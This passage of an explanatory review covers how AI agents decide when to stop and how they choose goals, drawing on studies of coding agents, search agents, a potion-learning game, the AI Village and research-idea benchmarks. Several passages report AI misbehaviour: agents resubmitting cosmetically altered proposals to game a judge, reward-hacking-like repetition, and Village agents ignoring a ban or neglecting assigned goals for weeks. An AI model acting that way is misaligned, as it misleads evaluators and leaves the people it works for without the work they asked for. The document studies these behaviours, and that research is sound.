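They also asked Qwen3.6-27B, when its tests first passed, whether it would submit its patch now. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, the patch was already correct. In the rest, about a third, the patch was wrong, so caution would be sensible if the agent could find and fix the errors, but in mini-SWE-agent it seldom did.

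A fresh copy of the model, shown only the issue, the patch and the test result, did somewhat better. Stopping when this copy first judged the work sufficient saved 14.0% of the cost. But it judged that 160 of 272 already correct patches needed more work, and stopping after two passes saved 20.8% on the same runs.

Training had a larger effect. In a method they call stop distillation, Yang and colleagues took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs on 115 tasks and cut them at the point where the same patch had passed the tests twice. They then trained the model on 215 examples of submitting at those points and 896 examples of continuing as it had before at earlier points. The trained agent then decided for itself when to stop on 256 other tasks.

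They repeated the training six times with different random seeds. On average, the trained agents cost 30.0% less and their solve rate was 1.2 points lower, with results ranging from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2. The saving is well established, but the experiments again did not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

Control experiments suggest that the agents had learned to respond to test results. Training on the same runs without examples of stopping saved nothing. An agent trained with stopping examples at random points gave up early and solved only 2.2% of the tasks. However, the properly trained agents also submitted without any passing test more often than before, so training had also made them somewhat hastier in general.

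In SWE-agent, where work after the first pass is more useful, the trained agent cut costs by 56.9% but solved 3.2 points fewer tasks. It had also learned the rule's mistakes, which Yang and colleagues tried to correct by using the hidden tests to label the first passing self-test at which each training patch was correct. The resulting agent lost 4.5 points. It couldn't learn to recognise those moments from what it could see during a run, probably because a correct patch and a subtly wrong one often look the same. So some of the lag comes from missing information that better judgement alone would not supply.

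### Searching on after useless results

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents act on what they believe, by recording their judgements separately from their actions. The researchers gave agents questions that require two facts, along with a search tool and a limit of eight actions. Sometimes the tool was broken and returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether it had been useful. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question would not influence the run.

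When the tool was broken throughout, the agents whose judgements were recorded judged its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents in the main comparison answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. When the software made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

One useless result is no reason to give up, since a new query might work or the tool might recover, but a sensible agent would become more likely to stop as useless results accumulated. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by comparing decisions made at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that stopped because of accumulated evidence would answer more often in the first group, while one that stopped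 based only on the number of steps taken would answer equally often in both. All four open models answered less often in the first group, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

The agents may not have known that continuing to search was a bad idea, because the basic prompt did not mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the researchers added this information, the three smaller open models did answer, but mostly with their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, these models waited until the sixteenth action. Telling the agents to answer after five useless results worked only partly for two of the open models and not at all for the other two. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them stop based on the count either.

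Mistaken beliefs about the value of searching explain some of this behaviour. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. This is better evidence than the lag of a failure to act on a judgement, because the researchers have the model's estimates of its chances.

Requiring the agent to answer after five useless results raised the average success rate across working, failed and recovering tools by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without this rule, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in line with the evidence, though Zhang and colleagues tested it on just 100 questions. The threshold of five suits their experiment, where a broken tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. If a tool took longer to recover, the rule could make the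 agent give up just before it did.

Answering immediately isn't always best, even when the tool is permanently broken. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 114 correct answers and 170 wrong ones, and the experiment gave no credit for admitting that the search had failed.

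## Why is there no answer key for choosing goals?

The experiments on stopping depend on an answer key that the agent can't see, usually a set of tests. Nobody has such a key for goal selection. It would have to show which available goal was most worth pursuing, or at least which ones were worth pursuing.

Software testers have a similar difficulty, which they call the oracle problem. They test a program by giving it an input and checking the output, so they need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people write some programs because they don't know the answer. Someone who writes a program to calculate a digit of pi that nobody has calculated can't look the digit up to see whether the program works. She called such programs non-testable.

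*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys how testers cope without an answer key. It defines the ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. Real oracles can be unsound, meaning they accept some wrong outputs, or incomplete, meaning they reject some right ones. The hidden tests in SWE-bench have both faults. They pass some patches that formal specifications show to be faulty, and they reject correct repairs in the SymPy task. People have still learned a lot from SWE-bench, so an answer key doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

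Each digit of pi has a correct value whether or not anyone knows it, but it is less clear that one goal can be correct in the same sense. Some arguments against an answer key for choosing goals imply that a best goal exists but is hard to identify, while others imply that there is no single best goal.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that choosing a problem is different in kind from solving one, because it combines theoretical significance, practicality, the needs of a field and limited resources in ways that are hard to specify formally. That may be true, but evaluators can sometimes do without a formal specification. For instance, the people who judged projects for the Remote Labor Index nearly always agreed without a detailed rubric. The difficulty of writing down a standard is therefore not enough to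 rule out an answer key.

### Whoever writes the key chooses the goal

If an evaluator gives an agent ten research problems and marks one as the correct choice, the evaluator has already chosen the goal. The score then measures how often the agent agrees with the evaluator.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) faced this problem in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, when they built 80 questions from 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each question describes a project's aim and results so far, then offers two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's own authors and one taken from a similar paper. For example, one project trains agents to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. Its authors recommended giving the agents tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Trehan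 and Chopra accept that the alternative could be the better direction, so they report "author alignment" instead of accuracy.

Another of Trehan and Chopra's questions was about a project that had built a scientific assistant, which passed requests to the right specialist agent 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, asked what the project should do next, calculated that a ten-step job would go right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and chose to work on long tasks. When asked instead to predict what the project's authors had chosen, it switched to the option they had recommended. Its first answer would be marked wrong under a key based on the authors' choices, even though the reason for it is sensible.

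The difficulty remains when more people write the key. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes how ten researchers spent two months looking for valuable unsolved problems to give to AI systems, and one of their criteria was that somebody could verify a solution. Those researchers made the choice that a test of goal selection would leave to the agent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger group by comparing AI agents' research proposals with the papers that a whole field went on to publish, but this still measures agreement with other people's choices.

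An evaluator can score an agent's choice of subgoal without choosing the subgoal first. An evaluator who wants a vending machine to make money can let the agent choose the products and count the profit. Wen and colleagues likewise scored their agents' methods without choosing them in advance. Bisht and colleagues give a harder case from battery research. Software can now propose materials with almost any property a chemist asks for, but the chemist has to decide whether poor conductivity, instability or difficulty of manufacture is holding batteries back. If the larger goal is a better battery, some answers are better than others, though it might take years to find out which.

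The larger goal has to come from somewhere too. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Or he says he needs his health to work, works for money and wants money for pleasure, but he can't say why he wants pleasure. Hume concludes that "something must be desirable on its own account". Aristotle had argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain of reasons would never end and our desires would be empty.

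An evaluator who keeps asking why an agent's goal is worthwhile eventually reaches a goal that somebody simply holds. For example, repairing a conversion function in scikit-learn prevents crashes, which lets researchers finish their analyses, which might lead to better medicines. Evidence can show whether each goal serves the one above it, but the test has to take the highest goal as given.

*Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a study that draws on Aristotle, argues, however, that people can reason even about their ultimate ends, by making them more specific in whatever way best fits their other ends. For example, maintainers who want to improve a library might decide that this means making it more reliable instead of adding features, because they also want volunteers to be able to look after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* raises the question of whether we can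 use the norms of reasoning to criticise our ends or only our means. If we can apply them to ends, an evaluator could mark down an agent whose goals conflict with one another. But several sets of goals might fit together equally well, so checking for conflicts wouldn't identify a single correct set.

For most work, the regress matters less than it seems to, because even the senior people who decide what a team should build next quarter work for an organisation that already has a purpose. An evaluator can state the purpose and test the choices made to serve it. The results may not hold for a different purpose, since an agent that chooses well when the aim is profit might choose badly when the aim is public health.

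### Nobody sees what the other goals were worth

*Selection regret* is the value of the best available goal minus the value of the goal the agent chose. In the invented project with ten issues, the best goal for agent B's two days had an expected value of 72 points and the one it chose had an expected value of 1.8, so its regret was 70.2. We can calculate this only because every issue in the example has a known value. In a real project, B would correct the misspelt label, and nobody would learn what the other repairs would have been worth.

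IdeaTaste has this problem on a large scale. Its agents write proposals using papers published up to the end of 2025, and a language model compares the proposals with papers from 2026. A proposal that matches no paper may be poor, or it may be a good idea that everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the unmatched proposals did worst. This suggests few of them were good ideas. But the reviewers judged how promising the work looked, and they may share the field's blind spots.

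When the options are small, an evaluator can carry out all of them. If ten issues take a day each, an agent can fix them all in ten days, using a separate copy of the repository for each, and the value of each repair is then much easier to judge. The same approach would be possible for some research projects. The project on weak and strong models cost about $18,000, so ten alternatives of that size would cost about $180,000, which a large laboratory could afford.

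Because luck affects the results, a reliable comparison requires repeated attempts. Suppose one research direction has a 50% chance of success and another has 30%. If the evaluator tries each once, the better direction succeeds alone 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7), the worse one succeeds alone 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3), and they tie the other half of the time. With 20 attempts at each, the better direction has more successes nearly nine times in ten.

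The results also depend on who does the work. A difficult project may be the best choice for a strong team and a waste of time for a weak one, so the evaluator should have the agent that chose the goal also carry out the alternatives, or say whose abilities the options' values assume. Some options can't be tested separately. For example, a company can't launch two products into the same market and observe each as if the other didn't exist. Trying every option on a list also shows only which of them was best, and doesn't measure an agent's ability to think of a better one.

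### Results can take years

In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory said no crystal could produce. Bisht and colleagues recount that other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. Shechtman received a Nobel prize for it 29 years after the discovery. An evaluator writing an answer key in 1983 might well have marked further work on the pattern as a mistake.

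*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for giving a research agent a distinct taste that it will not abandon after a failed experiment. The example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before most people recognised its importance.

These examples show that early opinion can be wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often. We remember Shechtman and Hinton because they turned out to be right, and we hear much less about people who were just as persistent with bad ideas. The result of a choice also doesn't always show whether the choice was good. Paying $10 for a 1% chance of $100 is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. An answer key based on eventual results therefore has to average over many choices, and it also arrives late.

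Results that arrive late can still serve as an answer key, and evaluators can avoid the wait in two ways. They can use past choices whose results are already known, although those results may have been in the model's training data. Or they can use goals that produce results quickly. IdeaTaste waited at most eight months for its comparison papers. Both methods depend on a sensible measure of how a project turned out, and measures such as citations have problems of their own. With quick goals, there is also the risk that an agent that is good at choosing a week's work may not be good at choosing a decade's.

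### Competent people want different things

Even if people knew all the results immediately, they might rank goals differently because they care about different things. Suppose a project's maintainers score three possible jobs on how much each would help current users and future contributors.

| Job | Help for present users | Help for future contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Repair file saving | 9 | 2 |
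| Rewrite a confusing module | 3 | 8 |
| Change the colour of a button | 1 | 1 |

If a maintainer gives weight *w* to present users and 1 − *w* to contributors, the repair is worth 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and the rewrite 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*). The two are equal at *w* = 0.5. Maintainers can therefore choose differently without any of them making an error, because the repair is better for those who care more about present users, the rewrite is better for those who care more about contributors, and the two are equally good for those who care equally about both.

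But all three should put the button last, because it is worse than the other options on both counts. An evaluator can therefore mark a choice of the button wrong without settling the disagreement about the repair and the rewrite. The answer key is complete if the instructions also state a weight. At *w* = 0.7, for example, the repair is worth 6.9 and the rewrite 4.5. At *w* = 0.5, the key should accept either.

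Experts often disagree about research. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* is a benchmark built on AI safety researchers' preferences between proposals. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. But even reviewers with the same values may disagree, because they may misread a proposal or make different predictions about it.

One of Trehan and Chopra's questions shows how a disagreement about facts can look like a difference in taste. The project had trained a model to produce research ideas, and the model had drifted towards simple ones. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the training objective, reasoning that the system already carried out more than 90% of ideas successfully. GPT-OSS-120B chose to improve the part that carries out the ideas, because that part succeeded less often on complex ones. The models disagreed about what was holding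 the project back, and trying both remedies could settle the question.

### Optimising for the key

An answer key can become less reliable once agents start optimising for it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, and half of an agent's proposals are good. If the agent submits each proposal once, 90% of the approved proposals will be good. Now suppose the agent makes cosmetic changes to each rejected proposal and resubmits it, up to ten attempts in total, and every attempt has the same chance of approval as the first. The judge then approves 65% of the bad proposals (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and nearly all the good ones, so only 61% of the approved proposals are good.

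The project that drifted towards simple ideas had a problem of this kind. Its developers rewarded the model for how well its ideas performed when the system carried them out. The average reward rose, but the best ideas got no better. The average was the wrong target if research is meant to find a few excellent ideas.

Trehan and Chopra's answer key would be easy to exploit. In 64 of their 80 questions, their recommendation resembles the project description more closely than the alternative does. A program that always picked the closer match would agree with them 80% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the best of the eight models they tested. Training a model on these questions might teach it to match text instead of judging research.

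Measurement can also narrow the choice of goals before any agent is involved. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and gradually treat everything else as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers, which found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6%. Scientists who use AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the publication and citation figures don't show how much AI contributed. Still, the analysis illustrates how scientists can do very well on individual measures while their field as a whole explores less.

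Goodhart's law limits how evaluators can use an answer key, but they can still have one if they keep it out of training and replace it regularly. Zhong and colleagues plan to score proposals written today against papers that don't exist yet, so no agent can memorise them, although an agent could still learn to propose whatever is fashionable. Tests of execution have the same weakness, as the leaked solutions in SWE-bench show. But when a patch passes the tests for a bad reason, an engineer can usually discover this by reading the code. Checking whether a goal scored well for a good reason takes much more work.

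### Partial keys

Testers who lack a full oracle often use a partial one, which can check only some outputs. Barr and colleagues describe several kinds. One compares the program with a second version that another team wrote independently. Another, called a metamorphic relation, is a rule that links the outputs for different inputs. A tester may not know the value of *e* raised to the power 0.3, but multiplying it by *e* raised to the power −0.3 must give 1. If a program's two answers don't multiply to 1, apart from rounding, at least one is wrong.

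*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this idea to AI models whose decisions nobody can check directly. A single violation of a consistency rule shows that the model has a fault, even if nobody knows the right answer.

The simplest rule for choosing goals is that the order of the options shouldn't matter. Trehan and Chopra presented each pair in both orders, and the models changed their choice in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs, depending on the model. A model choosing at random would change its choice in half the pairs. In *TASTE*, swapping two proposals moved models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. An evaluator can also change the stakes. If an agent plans to fix the crash first and then learns that the crash does ten times as much harm as it thought, with everything else unchanged, it should still fix the crash first.

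Passing these checks is weak evidence of good judgement, since an agent that always picked the option with the shortest description would also be consistent when the order changed. Comparing independent choices is weak evidence too. In 24 of Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative over Trehan and Chopra's recommendation in both orders. The alternatives may be better for reasons Trehan and Chopra missed, or the models may share a bias.

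Including plainly bad options is more informative. An agent might choose a bug that somebody fixed last week, an experiment that needs data nobody has, or a feature unrelated to the project's purpose. A key that rejects only these would be complete in Barr and colleagues' sense, because it would accept every good goal, but not sound, because it would also accept some mediocre ones. If seven of ten options are plainly bad, an agent choosing at random will pass 30% of the time. An agent that always passes has shown that it avoids serious mistakes, but not that it can pick the best of the other three. The reasons for rejection also need to be checkable facts rather than expert opinion, since many experts would have called Shechtman's five-fold crystals impossible.

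People learn to choose problems without an answer key. A researcher gets feedback from failed experiments, reviewers, colleagues and occasional successes, and much of it is late or mistaken. It can still improve the researcher's judgement if it is right more often than not. Someone who only carries out assigned projects gets much less of this feedback, because they never see the consequences of their own choices.

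Noisy feedback can support measurement for the same reason. Suppose labels correctly identify the better of two goals only 60% of the time, with random errors. An agent that always chooses the better goal will agree with the labels 60% of the time, and an agent that guesses will agree 50% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 percentage points, so the ten-point difference is easy to detect. With 100 questions, it is about 5 points, and the scores could easily mislead evaluators.

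Asking more questions averages out random errors in the labels, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the labels consistently favour fashionable topics, more questions will only measure more precisely how well an agent follows fashion. An agent with unusual but better judgement would lose points, so these labels are more useful for detecting ordinary competence than for recognising a researcher like Shechtman.

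### Why stopping is easier to score

With unlimited time and money, evaluators could overcome most of these difficulties. They still couldn't rerun a choice that changes conditions for everyone, such as a product launch. They also couldn't prove that the ultimate goal was the right one, or that a maintainer who puts contributors ahead of users is mistaken. A test can avoid the last two problems by stating its purpose and how much weight it gives each value. It then measures how well an agent chooses for that purpose, which is what most employers want to know.

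Judging when to stop requires fewer of these assumptions. In the earlier example of a program that may contain a defect, everyone who accepts the figures will stop checking at the same point, whether or not they think the program was worth writing.

This works only if the value of the agent's time is fixed. In the example of a repair that might never succeed, the right time to give up depended on the 5 units the agent could earn on another issue. Somebody has to set that figure by judging what the other issue is worth. A key can therefore show whether an agent stopped at the right time for a given goal, but to decide whether that goal deserved another day's work, the evaluator has to compare it with the other goals the agent could have pursued.

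## What do models choose when the goal is left to them?

An evaluator can let a model choose its own goal and record what it does, even without an answer key. This shows what the model tends to choose, but not whether its choices are good. Judging that requires comparing them with something, and most studies so far have used people's choices.

### An alchemy game with six goals

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a game that 175 people had played in an earlier experiment. The player is an alchemist's apprentice who can try to brew six potions. Each potion needs two or four ingredients in a particular order, which the player has to discover. On each trial, the player picks a potion, adds ingredients one at a time, and sees whether the flask fills.

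After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, the player chooses freely for 144 trials. A surprise test then covers each potion four times, without feedback. The human players received no extra money or course credit for learning the recipes.

The test is needed because a player can succeed on most trials without learning most of the recipes. Suppose player A discovers one recipe on the tenth trial and repeats it until the end. A succeeds on 135 of the 144 trials, or 94%, but knows only one of the six recipes and will score about 17% on the test.

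Player B tries to learn every recipe. Four of the potions take two ingredients from a choice of four, which gives 12 possible orders, and the other two take all four ingredients, which gives 24. If B never repeats a failed order, finding a recipe takes an average of 6.5 trials for the easier potions and 12.5 for the harder ones, so learning all six takes an average of 51. B can spend the other 93 trials making potions it already knows. It succeeds on about 69% of trials, fewer than A, but gets everything right on the test.

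Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times, using a text version of the game. The table gives averages.

| Player | Correct during play | Correct on the test | Goal entropy | Repeated the previous potion | Chose a two-ingredient potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
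| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Goal entropy measures how evenly a player spreads its choices over the six potions. If *p* is the share of trials in which the player chooses a given potion, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all six. It is 0 for a player that always chooses the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one that chooses all six equally often.

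People came close to the maximum. They tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn, although individuals varied a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro played much like B, and its scores of 0.70 and 0.99 are close to what B's method would produce.

GPT-5 played like A. In at least half of its runs, it chose one potion on all 144 trials. Its median test score was 0.17, or one recipe in six. Qwen3 32B usually behaved similarly.

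Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, but usually without finding the recipe. In at least half of its runs, it never brewed a potion successfully during the free trials. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first one on the list. Its runs usually consisted almost entirely of easy potions or almost entirely of hard ones, probably depending on which kind came first, so the similarity between its average share of two-ingredient potions and the human average is misleading.

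Molinaro and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, Claude and Qwen leaned towards easier potions. People leaned slightly towards harder ones, choosing two-ingredient potions a little less often than the 67% expected from random choice. Molinaro and colleagues also report that most models favoured the first potion listed. This bias was extreme in Claude and milder in Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. The average list position of Gemini's choices did not differ reliably from people's, GPT-5 showed no such bias, and Qwen preferred potions further down. Favouring the top of the list is a clear fault, as it was with pairs of research proposals.

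### Reasoning, personas and a newer model

The main experiment used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which might explain why it settled on one potion so quickly. Molinaro and colleagues therefore asked three of the models to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. GPT-5 then succeeded on 99% of trials and its test score rose to 0.32, but its goal entropy fell to 0.04. Reasoning made it better at brewing its chosen potion but did not lead it to try others.

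The other two models did spread their choices more. Qwen's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73 and its test score from 0.19 to 0.38. Gemini's entropy rose to 1.70, and it got every recipe right on the test.

Telling the models to respond as a university student earning course credit hardly changed how GPT-5 and Qwen chose. Gemini became less like a person in one respect. It cycled through all six potions about ten times per run, while people did so about twice.

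In other versions of the game, Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words. The models' choices of goal changed little, but Claude's success rate during play rose from 7% to 45% in the acrobatics version, so its poor results in the original game depended partly on the wording.

People played on a screen, while the models read text. To check whether this difference mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a newer model, play the online version through a browser. It repeated the previous potion 84% of the time, had an entropy of 0.30 and scored 0.18 on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated the same ingredients even after they had failed.

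The text format is therefore not the only reason for the difference from people. But this check was exploratory, and a model might also repeat itself because it has trouble reading the screen. The five main models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

### Choosing like a person and choosing well

The study measures how closely the models' behaviour resembles people's, which matters to researchers who want to use models in place of human participants. On this measure, Gemini's near-perfect test score and Claude's low score both count as failures to match people. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that matching human goal selection isn't always desirable.

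Whether GPT-5 chose badly depends on the purpose of the game, which the instructions did not specify. Repeating a known recipe works well for brewing as many potions as possible, but not for learning all six. Molinaro and colleagues compare this behaviour to reward hacking, the exploitation of a known way to get positive feedback. That seems harsh, because nobody had told GPT-5 that learning mattered. Still, the test shows that many people took an interest in learning the recipes without being asked, while most of the models behaved as if only the next success mattered.

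A second game in the same study has a stated aim, so its results better show how good the choices are. The player tries to fill as many fishing nets as possible, each with either crab, octopus or fish. Every round offers a different amount of each, and switching to another animal empties the net. When the offers change, the player has to decide whether a partly filled net is still worth finishing.

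People wait too long to switch in this game. An ideal player would be equally likely to stay or switch when switching has a net value of 0, but people reached this point only at a value of 3.2. GPT-5 waited even longer, until 4.6, and filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur switched too readily and filled only 20.1 nets.

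Qwen was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, 34.1. This may be partly because, when it switched, it chose the best alternative 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Gemini filled 39.0, about the same as people, although its training data may have included the original experiment's published data. People persist too long, so matching their persistence would not be a good target for any of these models.

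### Agents without a task

Both games offer a short list of goals. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no list. He told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, then ran each of six models three times. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle by writing itself a note for the next. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who wrote to them only in reply.

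Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project, o3 recalled how ants find food and devised a search algorithm that marks bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the algorithm but could not run it, so it worked through the code and found four faults. In one experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and then came up with a less specific prediction. One Claude Opus run moved from the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has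 been replaced to theories of consciousness.

GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus each followed the same pattern in all three of their runs, which suggests that models have strong default preferences. But three runs is a small number, and the consistency may partly come from Szeider's settings, which make a model's output less random. Grok's three runs followed three different patterns, though, even with some of the least random settings.

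The set-up probably also encouraged introspection. The instructions described the agent as existing in cycles and designed for exploration, and the agent couldn't browse the web or run code. The agent made itself the subject of 11 of the 18 runs, but it had little else to explore. The operator's replies also had an influence, as when the operator mentioned being mortal and the Claude Opus agent made finiteness the theme of its closing reflections.

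In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) studied an agent that could read and write files and run code, and that set itself a task at the start of each run. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker, a temperature converter, and several programs that check for perfect or square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the choices to how often such exercises appear in training data.

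Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes didn't record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without saying what the task had been, so it set itself the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when its instructions required it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied on the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

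Nachkov and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and described its behaviors without counting how often each occurred, so their results are weak evidence of how a large model would choose. They do show that an evaluator should check an agent's memory before attributing dull choices to its taste.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village gives agents much more freedom. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, gives each agent its own computer, internet access and a group chat. It usually assigns a goal but sometimes lets the agents choose. The Village began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

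During early free periods in 2025, the agents wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story and started an environmental data project, but spent two days trying and failing to share the project's sign-up form. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week that August in which Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a newsletter. The group spent much of its time documenting software bugs that were probably the agents' own mistakes.

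By October, the organisers wanted the agents to do something different. They told them to choose any goal except making documents, making spreadsheets or reporting bugs (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made computer-generated art, GPT-5 archived AI research papers, and o3 tried to build a program that would fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Claude Opus 4.1 began by surveying online courses but then wrote a policy document on AI ethics, despite the ban.

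The ban did not apply in December, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro went back to cataloguing supposed bugs. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), they stopped only after an organiser explained that most of the bugs were the models' own errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the Village's activity, and two Claude models exchanged philosophical letters with people. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on clearing their email inboxes, a side task the organisers had suggested.

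In February 2026, many of the agents chose to write about the Village itself. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes an archive of the Village's history, a timeline of 487 events, and a handbook that grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on how groups of agents work together, and said that nobody had read the first 51 in full. Some projects were for people outside the Village, including a kit for organising neighbourhood clean-ups and a tool that checks calendar files.

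The agents often chose work that they could do entirely in text and could always extend with another section. But the organisers also influenced these choices. In February they told the agents that one of the longest-serving models was about to retire, which encouraged retrospectives. They also urged the agents to keep acting instead of waiting, so an agent that decided nothing more was worth doing would have gone against that request.

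The agents worked on a fairly similar kind of project even when they chose a leader to set the goal. In AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, they elected DeepSeek-V3.2 and spent the week on an interactive fiction game and a knowledge base.

These accounts need some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. The model also took part in some of the weeks it describes, and in the October summary it calls itself the star of the first day.

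Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the events as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how common it is. Each model runs as a single copy with its own accumulated memory, so a habit may come from that copy's history rather than from the model. The agents also influence one another through the chat. When they competed to complete as many games as possible, they copied each other's choices. In separate runs without the chat, they stuck with the first game they found, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck with the first potion on the list.

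Assigning a goal doesn't always override these preferences. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5 and o3 spent weeks on spreadsheets and neglected their assigned goals. Agents from late 2025 generally kept to their tasks better than earlier ones, and GPT-5.2 had not shown this habit.

### The range of research ideas

The Village offers only a handful of choices per model, too few to measure a model's range. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared thousands of human and model research ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed a new study. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and model ideas, including its own, into seven kinds of motivation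 and seven kinds of method.

The models favoured connecting existing work more than people did. A need to link separate bodies of research motivated 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, and 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of model ideas and 5% of human ones. People more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had confused.

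Chen and colleagues also measured entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even spread across the categories. For motivations, entropy was 0.93 for people and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models. When two of the models were allowed to reason for longer, their range narrowed further. The share of ideas that set out to link separate research rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

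The task may have encouraged these ideas, since the models received several papers and had to find gaps across them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but all the models still started from a small set of related papers. The study also compares thousands of human research teams with one model at a time, and a single researcher who wrote 11,683 proposals would probably repeat themselves too. The narrow range matters most if many laboratories rely on the same few models for ideas.

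Individual ideas can be good even when their range is narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly better than the human ones for identifying a precise problem and avoiding generic wording, but they leaned heavily towards connecting existing work.

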